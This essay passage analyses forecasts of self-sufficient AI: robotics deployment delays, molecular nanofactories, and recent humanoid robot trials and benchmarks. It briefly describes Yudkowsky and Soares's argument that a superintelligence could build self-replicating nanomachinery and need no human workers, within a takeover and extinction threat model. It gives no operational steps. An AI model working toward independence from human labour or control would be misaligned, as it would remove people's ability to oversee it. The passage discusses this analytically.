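Brooks thinks that humanoids able to take over any human job "within decades" are a fantasy, but he expects plenty of useful robots. In September 2025 he made a forecast for the next fifteen years, and he repeated much of it in January 2026. He predicts that wheels will replace legs, with two wheels at first and perhaps more later. Some robots will have one arm and others two or three. A few will have five-fingered hands, but many will have a two-fingered gripper or suction cups. They will have extra cameras in their hands or low on their bodies, and some will sense light that people can't see. He expects companies to still call all of them humanoids, just as "self-driving car" now covers taxis with remote human staff.

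Brooks runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast. The forecast fits Lee's expectation that specialised machines will win. But it is less of a problem for self-sufficient AI than for humanoid companies, because self-sufficiency doesn't require one kind of robot to do every job. Specialisation would prevent self-sufficiency only if people kept doing the work that the machines didn't cover.

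### Delay or prevention

Most of these arguments are about delay. Slow approvals, thin margins, cautious customers and the time it takes to build factories would postpone self-sufficiency, but none would stop it if companies kept investing. Some obstacles would matter only while people were around. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size walking robot because it could badly injure someone if it fell, which is a serious problem in a care home but not in a mine with nobody in it.

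For machines to keep depending on human labour, at least one essential job would have to remain beyond any machine that AI systems could build. Lee raises that possibility with his bird analogy but doesn't name such a job. People might also deliberately keep essential work for themselves. Binder thinks a permanent ban would be very hard to maintain, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would soon be far richer. That argument is plausible over many decades, but in the shorter term a country would need chips and robots, and the few places that make them could refuse to sell.

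In reply to the argument about slow deployment, Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few years of diffusion (the lag between a technology working and everyone using it) is "a rounding error". He also expects AGI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because an employer can give a capable worker a task without first rebuilding the business.

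The first part of Binder's reply works only if diffusion takes just a few years. Lee's 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use, and Brooks's 20 or more, are about as long as the gap between 2030 and 2050. If AGI arrived in 2030 and robots then took another 15 years to spread, self-sufficient AI would arrive no earlier than 2045, well after the date by which Cotra thinks it more likely than not. Binder's reply is a better argument that an industrial explosion would happen eventually than that it would happen soon.

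Binder says his comparison with skilled labourers is stronger for software, because somebody still has to make the robots. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double after AGI arrives. So he also expects a delay, but a much shorter one than Brooks's historical examples would suggest. Part of the difference is that people did the engineering, construction and selling in all of those examples, while Binder assumes that AI could do most of that work.

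## The view that molecular or biological machines could arrive first

Most of the delays that Lee and Brooks describe affect large machines. Machines as small as bacteria might avoid many of these delays, because they could grow from a tiny seed and use simple chemicals instead of manufactured parts. When Cotra and Lee discussed self-sufficient AI, Cotra raised the possibility of "leapfrogging" robots with small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Other people hope for rigid, diamond-like machinery. It would be stronger and faster than anything alive, but nobody yet knows how to make it.

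### From assemblers to nanofactories

The best-known designs come from Drexler, the engineer behind the molecular arm that Freitas and Merkle describe. In his popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he proposed "assemblers", machines of molecular size whose arms would hold reactive molecules in place until they bonded. The biological and diamond-like routes were linked from the start, since the book's first chapter opens with a quotation describing protein engineering as the "first major step" towards engineering with molecules in general.

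In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler says that an assembler couldn't copy itself alone. It would also need chemicals for materials and energy, other tiny machines to process them, a polymer tape with instructions coded as bumps, and a reader to turn the bumps into arm movements. This is close to von Neumann's scheme, with the tape serving as the description, but it uses ordinary chemicals instead of the supply of finished parts that von Neumann assumed.

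Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), analyses gears and bearings a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, motors and computer processors roughly a hundred times larger, and a factory that could make and use them. Freitas points out in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that the phrase "universal assembler", which many readers associate with Drexler, appears in a section heading of Drexler's 1986 book but not in *Nanosystems*.

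The public still associated nanotechnology with "grey goo", meaning tiny robots that copy themselves out of control. Drexler and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in 2004 to correct this. Drexler (2004) summarised its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with machines that don't replicate themselves. His 2013 book *Radical Abundance* also emphasises factories.

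Phoenix's 2003 paper, *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, concludes that his nanofactory should be able to duplicate itself, even though the small machines inside it wouldn't reproduce independently. Similarly, a workshop can make the tools for a second workshop, but only if somebody orders them and delivers the metal. This kind of replication would be enough for self-sufficient AI if AI systems placed the orders and other machines delivered the supplies.

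Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, imagines a nanofactory in almost every home, with acetylene or propane piped in as natural gas is now. If people disappeared, machines would have to make the gas and maintain the pipes. A nanofactory that could make all its own parts might still depend on an ordinary chemical industry until it had built a replacement.

### How a nanofactory would work

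The proposed designs differ in detail, but the production process goes roughly like this:

1. **Intake.** A liquid or gas containing the feedstock flows past surfaces covered in binding sites, pockets that each fit one kind of molecule. Folding the surfaces, like the lining of the gut, makes room for more pockets.
2. **Sorting.** Machinery carries the captured molecules inside and leaves the impurities behind.
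3. **Preparation.** Each molecule goes onto a tool, which makes it ready to react.
4. **Mechanosynthesis.** The tool brings the molecule to a chosen spot on a growing part, where it bonds. Either a programmable device or a line of single-purpose machines repeats this in a planned order.
5. **Assembly.** Larger machines join the parts into blocks, the blocks into systems and the systems into a product. Suitably designed surfaces bond on contact, so they can do the work of screws.

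Drexler points out in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that ribosomes already carry out the basic chemical operations. They position reactive molecules one at a time, in the order specified by a strand of RNA, and join them into a chain. But ribosomes make only proteins, and Drexler wants machines that can work with many kinds of molecules.

The factory needs a huge number of "fabricators", Phoenix's term for small devices that do mechanosynthesis. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* calculates that a single fabricator, even at a million atoms a second, would take more than a billion years to build a gram of product. About 14 trillion of them could do it in an hour. The practical way to get that many is for fabricators to make more fabricators, and 44 doublings from a single one would be enough. So some self-replication would probably be needed at the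 beginning, even if the finished factory's machines never copied themselves. Phoenix expects a nanofactory to follow quite soon after the first fabricator, but nobody has built a fabricator yet.

Small parts can be assembled into large objects in few stages. Freitas and Merkle quote an example from Drexler in which robots build a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots build each piece from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on, reaching molecules after ten levels. A thousand pieces fit into a block ten pieces long, wide and high, so each level produces objects about ten times longer than the pieces that form them. Ten levels multiply length by 10 billion, from 0.4 nanometres to four metres.

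### Why smaller machines would work faster

Drexler's argument that molecular machines would be fast depends on a scaling law. Machine parts can move at about the same speed whatever their size, so smaller parts finish each movement sooner because they travel a shorter distance.

A robot arm one metre long, moving at one metre a second, would take about a second for each movement. If it carried a thousandth of its own mass each time, it would need 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to move parts equal to its own mass. An arm a million times shorter, one micrometre long, moving at the same speed and carrying the same fraction of its mass, would finish each movement in a millionth of a second and move its own mass in a thousandth of a second.

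An arm of length L moving at speed v makes about v/L movements a second. If each load is a fixed fraction of the arm's mass, the mass it moves per second, per unit of its own mass, is also proportional to v/L. An arm a millionth as long has only 10⁻¹⁸ of the mass, so it moves almost nothing by itself, but at the same speed a tonne of these arms would move a million times as much each second as a tonne of large ones. Drexler uses the same millionfold ratio to compare nanoscale machinery with ordinary factory equipment.

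A whole nanofactory wouldn't be a million times as productive, though, because its largest machines would be of ordinary size, and it could finish products no faster than they could put the last pieces together. Drexler therefore expects the whole process from raw materials to product to be about as productive as final assembly in a conventional factory. That would still be a big improvement, because conventional manufacturers also need mines, smelters and parts factories before final assembly can start. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* says that, if Drexler's calculations are right, his machines would make products about ten times faster than today's factories, at a tenth of the price.

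Heat is another problem, because it keeps every molecule jiggling. Drexler treats a molecular tool as a spring and calculates how far heat would move it. With a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, the typical displacement at room temperature is about 0.014 nanometres, a tenth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A typical tolerance is about 0.15 nanometres, and moving the tool that far off target would take more than 50 times the typical thermal energy, so it would very rarely happen by chance.

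Drexler concludes that designers could keep errors from this cause to around one in 10¹⁵ operations. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so building it with one operation per atom would still produce about 50 million mistakes. He accepts that a nanofactory would have to keep working despite faulty parts. Errors also limit how small the machines can usefully be. According to Freitas and Merkle, errors in the pistons that would carry power and control signals become much more common as the pistons get shorter.

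### Diamond-like machinery, proteins and cells

These calculations apply to stiff structures in which strong chemical bonds hold every atom in place, as in diamond. Drexler chose such structures largely because they are easy to model. A small error in the simulated forces hardly changes the predicted shape of a rigid part, but it can change how a protein is predicted to fold, because folding depends on a fine balance between many weak forces.

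Drexler also expects stiff structures to be among the hardest to make. Chemists can more easily make flexible chains that fold up, and larger structures whose parts come together by drifting in water. So the performance figures he is most confident in are for machines that would come late in a long development process, and they can't be applied directly to the proteins that would come first.

Proteins and cells are hard to predict from physics, but they already exist, and cells copy themselves from simple chemicals without a factory. Most of their machinery works only in water and is much weaker than metal or diamond. An AI population would also need computers and electricity, which cells that made only more cells wouldn't provide. Designers would have to get cells to build quite different things, or to make tools that could build them.

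A commenter on Forethought's industrial explosion note suggests large biological robots as an intermediate possibility. They would be at least as capable as animals, and would grow quickly and then build factories. The commenter thinks they would be easier to develop than full nanotechnology and wouldn't depend on worldwide supply chains. Biological robots would avoid the problem of making precision gearboxes, but the factories would presumably still have to make chips.

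### Doubling in days or weeks

In the nanotechnology stage, the last in their industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar think production could double in days or weeks.

One reason is that machines could keep improving the machines that make them. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues that the case for this self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software, and discusses weekly doublings. Davidson and Hadshar's other reason is that populations of fruit flies and rats can double in days or weeks, although each animal has senses, muscles and a brain. Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, draws a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. The summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, says that a machine economy that copies all its components every few months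 "could be a conservative estimate".

The animals show that no law of physics prevents complicated machines from doubling in days, but they are weaker evidence that an industry could do it. Fruit flies eat sugars and amino acids that other organisms have already made, much as a factory might buy most of its parts. Algae are a better comparison because they grow from sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, and many strains double in 10 to 20 hours. But a machine economy would have to make chips and power stations as well as more machines, while algae only have to make more algae. Any capacity the economy used for other products would slow its own copying.

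Freitas and Merkle report an observation by the nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall that nanofactories and living things follow different scaling laws, so we can't infer a nanofactory's doubling time from that of an animal with the same mass.

If such fast growth is possible, molecular machines could start late and still overtake robots. With enough materials and energy, a tonne of machinery that doubled every week would become a billion tonnes in 30 weeks, compared with 30 years if it doubled every year. However, Davidson and Hadshar's argument is about speed of growth, and they still expect robot factories to come first. For molecular machines to come first, somebody would have to invent them before robots took over most physical work.

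### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like this

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think a superintelligence could make that invention. They give their reasons in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The case for this view begins with cells. Algae, for example, are microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Ribosomes are also general-purpose machines. Essentially the same ribosome makes the proteins of bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines, and only the instructions differ. Proteins can then make other materials, as they do when an animal grows bone or a tree grows wood.

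Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that engineers could do much better than evolution. Evolution changes designs in small steps, and each usually has to be useful by itself. So a molecular arm that is useless until it is complete would be very unlikely to evolve, even if it were fairly simple to build. They count only three known cases of freely rotating wheels in the history of life, all molecular.

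Evolution also relies on protein, which is a weak material. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond has an energy of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, while the forces that fold proteins are at least ten times weaker. Weak forces make it easier for a random mutation to produce a slightly different protein that still works, but an engineer who can plan ahead doesn't need that advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a 1998 design by Freitas for an artificial red blood cell to show how much room for improvement there might be. He calculated that a tiny pressure tank of diamond or corundum could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells. They don't insist that this exact design would work. They also treat *Nanosystems* as a low estimate of what is possible, because Drexler often chose designs that were easy to analyse instead of the best ones. For example, *Nanosystems* includes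 a rough sketch of an arm with millions of atoms, and somebody later designed a similar machine with 2,596 atoms.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could get from today's biology to that kind of machinery by using ribosomes to make proteins, using the proteins to make smaller and more precise tools, and using those tools to build with stronger materials. It could end up with tiny factories that double in number every hour, take their materials from the air and their energy from sunlight, and join together into structures as large as power plants. An AI that had them would need no mines, humanoid robots or human workers.

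The move from proteins to diamond looks like the weakest part of the technical argument. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and Yudkowsky sees little reason to think it would be physically difficult for them to make diamond. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* calls this "very wrong", because enzymes can't stabilise the short-lived intermediate stages needed to add carbon atoms to diamond. If that is right, there is no direct route from enzymes to diamond, though a longer one through other materials might still work. Drexler expects a series of intermediate technologies and describes the development paths as "lengthy yet accessible".

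### Physical limits and expectations about AI

Biologists have observed cells copying themselves. The claim that rigid molecular machines could be faster and stronger than cells comes from a physical calculation, which may contain mistakes but doesn't depend on any view about AI. But the claim that these machines could arrive before robots have replaced human labour rests on what Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be capable of.

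Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out nanotechnology. They believe it could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, fitting a year of thought into less than an hour. They also regard the engineering as mostly a thinking problem and don't expect the testing to take very long. They say a superintelligence might find something better, and that their argument about human extinction doesn't depend on nanotechnology. The takeover story in their book doesn't use a general ability to build with atomic precision.

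One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows why a calculation of what is possible doesn't provide a date. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the information in the world's books could fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. They rightly admire the prediction, but more than 60 years later, the storage element in a two-terabyte memory card is wider than Feynman's cube and holds only 1/57 as much information. AI might have made that progress much faster, but we couldn't have worked out how much faster from Feynman's calculation.

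In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, asks how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with a large number of AI workers as capable as people, or with workers a hundred times as fast. Hardly anybody has tried to estimate this. Epoch could think of only one person, Binder, who had publicly done this sort of analysis for any technology, and his work was on energy production after AGI.

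Cotra's claim is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's, and easier to defend. She told Lee that it was "hard to bound the probability" of superintelligence leading to nanobots "to a very low number". She didn't call this the most likely route or give it a probability. In her scenario, superintelligent systems in a data centre would direct people and robots in laboratory research, so they would still need human labour until the new machines worked.

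Lee gives self-sufficient AI of any kind less than a 10% chance within 20 years, so he must give this route less than 10% too. Cotra thinks she and Lee disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best human scientists could discover radically new technology.

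## Whether robots can do the manual work people do

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how close anyone is to building a robot that can do a person's manual work.

In late 2026, the best-documented household robots can make beds and fold towels in homes they have never entered, but they fail at such chores nearly half the time. One humanoid has spent ten months loading metal parts in a car factory. None of these robots comes close to being able to start an unfamiliar manual job as a new employee would.

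Most working robots are older types. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites an industry count of five million industrial robots in 2025, including those that don't use recent AI. Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still in "kindergartens", where they learn from human operators or in simulators.

### From camera images to movements

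A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns from many robots and tasks and turns camera images and instructions into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the company Physical Intelligence built. It has about five billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Most of them come from a model that had already learned to connect pictures with text, so the network could already associate pictures of a fridge with the word before it learned to control a robot.

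Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen. One part of the system picks the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door". Those words don't specify how to grip the handle, so another part generates pictures of what the robot's cameras should see once the door is open. The main network combines these with recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs an "action chunk", a short sequence of movements for the arms and grippers. The robot often carries out only part of the chunk before the network produces another from new images.

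The network learns mainly by imitation. A person controls a robot by teleoperation while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the network until it predicts the commands well. It does this by raising the average of log π(a | o, C), where a is the recorded chunk of movements, o is the recent images and joint positions, C is the instruction and any other context, and π is the probability that the network gives to those movements. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who describes the usual routine as puppeteering a robot through an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds and repeating it hundreds of times.

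If half the operators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained by plain imitation may average the two paths and knock the cup over. It will also copy people's mistakes. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its speed, a quality score from one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions specify fast, high-quality movement without mistakes. The labels let the company train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them.

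In reinforcement learning, the robot tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat movements that scored well. It can discover movements that no operator demonstrated, but a real robot practises slowly and may break things. π0.7 learned partly from recordings of robots that had already improved in this way. Ai and colleagues report that the model matches much more specialised models on difficult jobs such as operating an espresso machine.

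Video of people at work is far more plentiful than recordings of teleoperation, but it shows only what hands did and contains no robot commands. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has a collection called Index with more than 16 million clips of human behaviour. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that the company is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores.

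Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a reasoning model that works out where things are, what they can be used for and what to do next, and a control model that moves the robot. The reasoning model does better with more computing time. But most of its tests are questions about images, which a model could answer correctly without being able to pick anything up.

Ai and colleagues say that earlier models often struggled even with instructions from their own training unless engineers tuned them for the task, and that π0.7 can do several complicated jobs without such tuning. It can also learn from speech. A person talked a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer step by step, and the company could then use the recorded coaching to train the robot to do the job alone.

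Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) invited customers of the company's commercial service to upload data from their own robots and fine-tune a model for each application. The general model reduces the amount of new data they need, but someone still has to collect some for each application. So π0.7 is a step towards a general-purpose robot, but customers don't have one yet.

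### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks thinks this kind of training won't produce human dexterity, because it leaves out touch. He notes that handling objects has remained hard for roboticists since 1961, when Heinrich Ernst, a student at MIT, got a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Laboratories have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong and durable enough for industrial use. Some do one task well on video but can't do much else.

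Companies hope that neural networks can learn dexterity from enormous numbers of videos, as they learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write text from enormous numbers of examples. When Brooks published his essay in September 2025, Figure and Tesla were both pursuing this approach. Tesla had moved away from motion-capture suits and teleoperation, and its workers instead wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts.

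Brooks answers that the earlier successes depended on people choosing the right input. Engineers usually cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands before a speech system learns from it. These methods came from telephone engineers, who had worked out what a listener needs to hear to understand a distant speaker. Image systems receive pixels arranged in a grid, and the networks that process them have a structure based on the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text, and writing is a technology for storing what people say.

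Cameras and microphones can record a scene so that someone far away can see and hear it years later, but no device can record what a hand feels and play it back. Brooks concludes that it is "probably dumb" to expect a machine to learn dexterity before people know how to measure and store the sensations that dexterity relies on.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some pick up the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also register stretch and force. In two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it, first normally and then with anaesthetised fingertips. The first attempt takes seven seconds. In the second, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it round, and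 takes about four times as long.

Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. He gives an example of better data from an experiment by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed alongside it. The person's fingers move the robot's fingers, and the person feels some of the forces on the robot's joints. Touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact. Brooks sees this as progress, but a long way from capturing everything a human hand senses.

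He also suspects that the networks are learning the wrong thing. They usually learn which movement to make in response to current sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. A robot would therefore have to learn both how to plan a delicate job and how to change the plan in response to each sensation.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told journalists that the problem was a few years from being solved, and less than five.

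### Grippers, cameras and numb fingers

The match experiment supports Brooks less than it appears to. The woman did light the match, and she had spent her life learning to use her fingertips before losing the feeling in them all at once. One of Brooks's readers points out that an algorithm trained on other inputs from the start might find another way to do the task. A robot that took four times as long as a person could still be useful, because if it worked all 168 hours of the week, it would do slightly more than a person who worked 40.

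When another reader suggested that slow robots would be good enough, Brooks replied that current approaches wouldn't learn the tasks at all, even slowly. The experiment doesn't show this, since the woman mainly lost speed. It also doesn't show that sight is enough, because she could still feel with the rest of her fingers and sense force through her muscles.

A third reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job as a law clerk. Brooks watched videos of her and found her dexterity very different from other people's and well short of what factory work or nursing requires. As an example of a task that needs touch, he described reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising the objects by feel and pulling out the right one, which cameras outside the bag can't help with.

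Brooks told a reader that he objects to relying on ordinary colour cameras alone, not to other kinds of sensor. This narrower claim is easier to defend, and it also makes the problem easier to fix, because a company could add touch sensors to its robots' fingers. However, millions of existing videos contain no touch data for the robots to learn from.

Language models are an awkward precedent for Brooks. Many researchers believed that a machine could never use language well without some experience of the things words refer to, and he admits that language models did far better without it than anyone expected. Perhaps enough video could likewise make up for missing touch. But the reader who made this comparison also noted that people had already put an enormous amount of text on the internet, while nobody has an equivalent store of data about dexterity. That is presumably why Figure is paying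 for such data.

The most direct reply to Brooks is that simple grippers with cameras already do delicate work. Ai and colleagues list the inputs to π0.7 as camera images and joint positions, with no touch sensor, and report that it can peel vegetables, fold boxes and make espresso. Peeling is a good test because the blade has to press on the vegetable with about the right force. Joint positions may supply some of the missing information, though, because an arm that stops short of its commanded position is meeting resistance.

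Holson's account of teleoperated training helps explain which tasks have gone well. He says folding towels and T-shirts doesn't require much force at the wrist. The hand only has to open and close, the camera can see whether it is holding the cloth, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Fitting a bearing into a gearbox differs in all these respects. The success of grippers and cameras is therefore good evidence that much manual work needs less touch than people use for it, but weak evidence about jobs where the hand hides the object or an error of a millimetre matters.

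π0.7 also goes some way to meeting Brooks's complaint about planning, because it chooses subtasks and pictures their results before it moves. The plan changes in response to what the cameras see, however, and not what the fingers feel.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published the most informative test so far of whether a robot's skills carry over to new places. It took humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had collected no data, and had them make beds, fold towels and tidy toys into a basket. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, Figure used the same version of the model in every home for a given task.

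The robots completed 56% of 420 trials. Partly finished tasks earned no credit. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*, a Taiwanese news report, gives success rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys.

Figure also tested a model that had the same training for the three tasks but hadn't first learned from the Index videos. It succeeded only 9% of the time. Because Figure held the other training conditions constant, this is strong evidence that robots can learn something useful from human video, which is the bet that Brooks criticised. Figure also found that its model predicted physical movement more accurately when trained on more video, and it expects that to continue.

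But the chores were largely the kind that Holson says can be done without touch. Figure had also trained the model on all three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes were new to the robots. Tidying toys, which vary most in shape, had the lowest success rate. This may be because odd shapes are hard to grasp, or just because a floor covered in toys gives the robot more chances to fail. The results are the company's own, and no independent group has reviewed them.

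Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran a more independent test, although it was a simulation. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes the results, released on 25 November 2026. Nine general AI models wrote code to control a virtual version of Unitree's G1 humanoid, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Separate software kept the robot balanced. Each model practised each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, and was then tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

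OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 46.1. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving any packages. But none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

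These results show that navigation is well ahead of grasping, at least for models of this kind. Grasping may have failed because of the virtual hands, the simulated contact between surfaces, the code that the models wrote, or a combination of these, and the results don't show which. A robot foundation model trained on thousands of real grasps might have done better.

An experiment with real robot arms isolated the cause more clearly. Robocurve had a model from the GPT-6 Astra family control arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, the arms succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools, developed with OpenAI's coding system, that let the model change the speed of movement and send several commands at once without waiting for another AI response. With the same arms and model, all 10 attempts succeeded and the median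 time fell to four minutes.

Ten attempts is a small sample, but the fall in time is large enough to show that control software was limiting those arms. Even so, they took four minutes to do a job that takes a person a few seconds, and the AI processing cost an average of $12.72 per attempt. At that rate, the computing alone would cost about $190 an hour, over six times the $30 wage in Binder's calculation.

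Speed is harder to judge for robot foundation models. Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 on a robot for which its training included no laundry, and it folded T-shirts about as well as expert operators did when they first tried to control that robot remotely. Those operators were working through an unfamiliar machine, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with people folding shirts by hand. One of the customer videos that Physical Intelligence published with its commercial service plays at twice real speed, so the robot looks faster than it is.

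### Why 99% is not enough

A success rate that sounds high for a single movement can be too low for a whole job. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, then the job succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

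A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would fail at about two in five 50-step jobs. With a 99.9% success rate per step, it would fail at one in 20.

By the same formula, Figure's improvement from 9% to 56% means that its robot failed about a quarter as often at each step, more or less regardless of the number of steps. To reach 99%, the robot would have to cut its failures per step by a further factor of nearly 60. Lee made a similar point about Waymo's software.

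The formula underestimates the reliability of robots that can correct their own mistakes. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99% of steps, notices nine out of ten of its failures, and retries once after each failure it notices. Its success rate on a 50-step job would rise from 61% to about 95%, roughly the same as if it failed a tenth as often at each step. Figure says its robots recovered from some mistakes without direct human help. Noticing failures and retrying may therefore be a faster way to make robots reliable than perfecting every movement.

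But some mistakes can't be undone. When Artificial Analysis added a breakable dish to its simulation and told the models it was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once. Brooks's argument also applies here, because a robot can save a slipping object more easily if it can feel the object start to slip.

Reliability also determines how many people a group of robots needs. A robot that handles 72 parts an hour, the average rate in the BMW trial described below, would need help about every 83 minutes if it placed 99% of them correctly. At 99.9% it would need help every 14 hours, and at 99.99% roughly every six days if it worked around the clock. If each stoppage took two minutes to clear, one person could in theory look after about 40 robots even at 99%.

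That factory could be very profitable. For AI to be self-sufficient, though, other robots would have to clear the stoppages, and a robot that is bad at handling the unexpected is likely to be bad at clearing them too.

### BMW and Tesla

Of the recent trials, the one at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, provides the longest record of a humanoid doing factory work. Over ten months in 2025, a Figure 02, an earlier model than the one that went into people's homes, picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. According to Market Business News, BMW says the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation and helped produce more than 30,000 cars.

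The robot at BMW's factory handled an average of about three parts per car, or one every 50 seconds, and worked around 29 hours a week. The average isn't a measure of its top speed, because the robot may have had to wait for the production line. The count of parts also doesn't show how often a person had to step in, which would be the most useful number for judging whether the robot could work alone. BMW had to put up extra safety barriers and partitions and improve the factory's 5G coverage.

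The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can repeat one fairly precise task for months. It is weaker evidence of general skill, since the robot did the same job throughout and handled stiff metal parts. It also doesn't refute Brooks's prediction, which was about profitable use, because the numbers of parts and cars don't show that the robot was worth its cost.

Tesla's recent statements about robot hands are surprisingly cautious for a company that plans to sell humanoids in huge numbers. In October 2026 it began making its Optimus robot on a high-volume line in Fremont, California. In a letter to shareholders quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Tesla calls these robots its "first production-quality bots" and says the manufacturing process is good enough for a commercial product.

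The robot itself isn't ready for customers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors the same day that the company still had to improve the AI, the electromechanical design and the reliability, and make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He expected this to take until around the end of 2027, when Tesla would start delivering robots to other companies.

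An Optimus engineer said that the hand and the custom gears were among the hardest parts of the hardware, and that the gears' reliability was still a concern. Musk agreed that the hand was the main problem. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but able to survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. Lee had used almost the same example to explain why robots might never match people. Tesla evidently regards the hand as an engineering problem it can solve in about a year.

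IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away* (November 2026) says that the robot's hands also need more dexterity to handle objects of different shapes and sizes. Tesla is working on software that can adjust when something moves unexpectedly or a task goes wrong. That month Optimus handed out packets of snacks at a robotics conference in Austin, Texas, but a person controlled it remotely. Musk nevertheless predicted that the robot would wash dishes, dry them and put them away within 12 to 18 months.

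Lack of data is part of the reason for the delay. Tesla collects driving recordings from millions of cars but has nothing similar for Optimus. Musk said that to get the training data "we actually need to make a lot of Optimi" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise at an "Optimus Academy". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, said the robots would begin by watching people and then learn by trying things themselves.

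This differs significantly from the approach that Brooks criticised. A robot that practises can discover what happens when it squeezes too hard, even if no video shows how the squeeze felt. Whether it learns to handle things gently will depend partly on what its fingers can sense. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the first robots from the line are going to the academy before Tesla puts them to work in its own factories.

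Other companies expect to keep people involved after the sale. 1X, a rival of Figure, is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot that it says will arrive with basic autonomy. Owners can book a remote expert to supervise the robot during unfamiliar or complicated chores. The service may be a sensible way to collect data, but a robot that needs it hasn't replaced human labour.

### How to tell whether hands or control are the limit

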